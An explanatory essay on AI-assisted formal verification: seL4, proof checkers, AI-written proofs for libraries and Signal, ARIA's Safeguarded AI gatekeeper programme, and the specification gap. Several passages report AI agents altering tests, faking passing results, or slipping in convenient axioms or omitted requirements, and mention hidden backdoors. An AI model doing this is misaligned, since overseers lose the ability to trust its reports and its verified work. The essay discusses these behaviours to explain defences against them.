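In the 2026 research agenda *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange proposes that an agent should continually estimate how far its model differs from reality in each part of its environment. For example, a warehouse delivery robot's model might predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never met the forklifts that sometimes drive there. A verifier that tracked how much evidence supported each prediction would mark the shortcut as uncertified and send the robot by the main corridor.

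Delgrange also proposes that the agent keep every model consistent with its data, and change its policy only if the change is an improvement in all of them. If the environment changed, a language model would write a new model as a program. A standard verification tool would then check the program and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program.

This addresses a real weakness, since a single overall error rate can hide that a model is excellent in one place and useless in another. But the paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of a model's error are overly cautious and often assume that the agent has explored everywhere. Methods that compare all plausible models need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. The programs that language models write may be inconsistent, and repeated verification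 may be too slow.

As of 2026, methods like these are uncommon and impractical for frontier AI systems, and nobody can use them to give strong assurances about how such a system will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrower goals that might be achievable sooner, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. In each case, engineers design the device themselves and can make it match the model.

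## What changes when AI writes the proofs?

Computers are the clearest example of machines that engineers can build to match a model. Yet until recently, people had formally verified very few programs, mainly because it took so much labour.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of the memory and hardware. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4's code follows its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a somewhat higher figure of 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. Even at the lower figure,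 each person verified only about two lines of code per working day. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

The HACMS programme, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and had professional attackers try to break in. In the helicopter test, the attackers started with control of one part of the computer system and couldn't get into the rest. The proof of seL4 concerns how programs on the same computer can affect each other, so it doesn't guarantee that the autopilot flies well.

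### Proofs from an untrusted author

A formal proof is a list of statements. Each one has to be an axiom or an assumption of the theorem, or follow from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the author to conclude B from A and "if A then B". If line 40 states B and cites lines 12 and 31, a checker only has to confirm that one of those lines is A and the other is "if A then B". The check doesn't depend on what A and B mean or how the author thought of them.

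Finding a proof may take years, but the program that checks it can be short. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to two early systems, Stanford LCF and Edinburgh LCF. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel likewise checks every step, so bugs in the rest of Lean can't make it accept a false theorem.

People can accept a proof that passes the checker without trusting its author. Language models sometimes produce convincing nonsense, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this does no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The network that had to prove its answers about greatest common divisors worked on the same principle.

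A proof is also harder to fake than a test result. Yao notes that AI programming agents sometimes change the tests, write code that works only on the test cases, or pretend that the tests have passed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple points out that a proof has to cover every case, which leaves an AI much less room for such tricks.

An AI could still change the theorem or add a convenient axiom, and then give a valid proof of the wrong thing. The developers therefore have to fix the statement in advance and prevent the AI from changing it. AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system, accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

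### From exercises to Signal

AI systems are now good enough at mathematics to do much of this work. Galois, a verification company, reports in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI helped solve several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems also translated proofs that had won Fields Medals into Lean, filling in steps the human authors had left out.

Writing a program and proving it correct is a separate skill, which some researchers call vericoding. A 2025 benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications, and language models must write a program that provably meets each one. ARIA reports that models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the author usually writes more of the proof.

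By May 2026, GPT-5.4 could solve 95% of 423 Lean tasks from the benchmark when Yao allowed it up to 50 calls per task. The two Lean figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of tasks. Newer American models did about as well as older ones when Yao ran them without extended reasoning under the original procedure. Performance improved greatly when the models could search Lean's library of existing theorems and keep trying. Yao concludes that researchers now need harder benchmarks based on modern code.

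Verifying real software has also become faster. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse shared data. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the proof is 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired proofs that broke, but Sergey still had to think of the new proof strategies.

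Other teams have built more automatic procedures. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes one for cryptographic code written in Rust. A program translates the code into Lean, a library supplies the mathematical definition of what the code should compute, and AI provers write the proofs.

The largest projects are from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs are about 900 times as long as seL4's. They apply to the compiled code, the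 instructions the processor runs, so a mistake in compiling the program can't invalidate them.

In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs about the messaging app Signal, also at the level of processor instructions. The properties include forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) says only that there were more than three million. The work used Signal's existing code unchanged, but according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it covers a small test program for one-to-one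 messaging, not Signal's whole code library.

In all these projects, AI wrote proofs about software that people had designed. In another project, an AI wrote both the program and its proof. De Moura, who created Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. The AI then proved that compressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original.

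### Britain's test of the gatekeeper plan

Making proofs easy to produce removes one obstacle to Guaranteed Safe AI, the plan to verify an AI's actions against a model of the world. The largest public attempt at this is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027.

The programme's original aim was a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check the real-world consequences of another AI's actions. Its first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes three parts. Language models would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, which experts could audit, and a specification of what counts as safe. Other models would search for proofs that an AI system meets the specification with high enough probability. A training procedure would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.

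Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or planning clinical trials. The gatekept system had to be more efficient and more robust than existing operations. Success was meant to persuade governments and companies that they could agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple judged such an agreement realistic if the research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

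The programme had three branches, for tools, machine learning and applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams across the UK would work on the applications branch (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning branch, which was going to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. Dalrymple, who was still the director, explained in the interview with ARIA that the programme would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and general-purpose models seemed likely to gain the necessary skills soon without the programme's help.

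Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of the applications branch but let the existing pilots finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the branch was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This relied on the possibility that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA now considers disproved.

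In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the overall change of direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18 million went to the tools branch. Timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

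According to the call for proposals, security is a promising place to start because many attacks consist only of sending data to a computer, and they succeed when the software does something its designers didn't intend. If a proof shows that the software always stays within its specification, such attacks have nothing to exploit. The agency estimates that they cause 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers' products, which proofs about code don't prevent.

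One of the original pilots concerns the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for AI. ARIA says the team is working with companies to build and test AI systems for these uses, but gives no figures for how safe or effective they are.

So we can learn little from these changes about whether a gatekeeper can work. ARIA's reason for dropping the original demonstrations was not that a model of a power grid had turned out to be wrong or a proof impossible. But the new focus postpones the hardest part of the plan, modeling surroundings that nobody designed. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, the thesis suggests the goal may have to shift from proving them correct to proving them consistent.

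### A right specification

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts lists, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the AI can prove that it does. The company can fix this by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. But few programs have a complete specification this short.

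The theorem about zlib has a similar gap, because a program that returned all data unchanged would satisfy it. The AI's version presumably does compress data, since it also passed zlib's tests, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes turning what people want into formal specifications as a grand challenge for reliable programming in the age of AI agents. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to examine these most carefully.

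In the Signal project, 6.5 million lines of proof rely on about 26,000 lines that the kernel can't justify, which contain the specifications and a model of the processor. Nobody has to read the other 99.6%, but the part that people have to examine and trust is still three times as long as the program code of seL4.

Sometimes existing software can serve as the specification. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved that a faster version of some arithmetic software was equivalent to the original. Nobody has to write a new specification in such cases, but any mistakes in the original carry over to the faster version.

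AI can also help write specifications. AlphaProof Code uses an agent for this, guided by people. Lean's kernel checks proofs, but it can't detect a bad specification. If an AI leaves out an important requirement, by mistake or on purpose, the proof will still pass. People therefore need other ways to find the omission, such as asking for examples of strange behaviour that the specification would allow.

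ARIA also plans to use attackers in its security projects. In each eight-week cycle, the developers get six weeks to build and verify a system, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it. Successful attacks can reveal mistakes in the specification. If the attackers fail, that is some evidence that the specification is right, but not proof.

### The unverified remainder

Even with a good specification, developers rarely verify everything. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, found thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developers had partly verified. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover. One of them, a mistake about the order in which computers store bytes, had caused decryption failures in Signal. The proofs could be correct, but users who heard that a library was "formally verified" might reasonably think that the proofs covered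 all of it.

Proofs about compiled code reduce this problem by covering more of what the computer does. But they need an exact model of the processor, and ARIA notes that manufacturers usually describe their processors only in ordinary language, in documents hundreds of pages long. These documents can be ambiguous enough for two manufacturers to interpret them differently. A model of the processor's instructions may also leave out physical effects, such as changes in power use that reveal a secret key.

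A model of the physical world is even harder to get right. Lean's kernel can check a proof that the braking car stops in time, but not whether the road is icy. An AI that writes proofs faster can help engineers explore more assumptions, for example by proving a separate stopping distance for each type of road surface, but someone still has to measure the surfaces.

### The network that wrote the code

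A proof about a program also guarantees nothing about the AI that wrote it. The zlib theorem would still hold if the AI had a hidden backdoor, and it doesn't show how the AI will behave on its next task.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. A manufacturer can have an AI write the braking program and then install only the program in the car. Developers can also have AI write the guards and interpreters that restrict AI agents, and prove that these enforce their rules. As AI gets better at writing verified programs, more tasks may move from networks to programs that people can check.

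But this doesn't help when people need the network itself, for instance to recognise pedestrians or answer a patient's questions. A guarantee would then require a proof about the network's weights. AI can search for such proofs faster than people can, but it can only succeed if a short enough proof exists. Gross and colleagues' work on tiny transformers gives reason to doubt that one always does.
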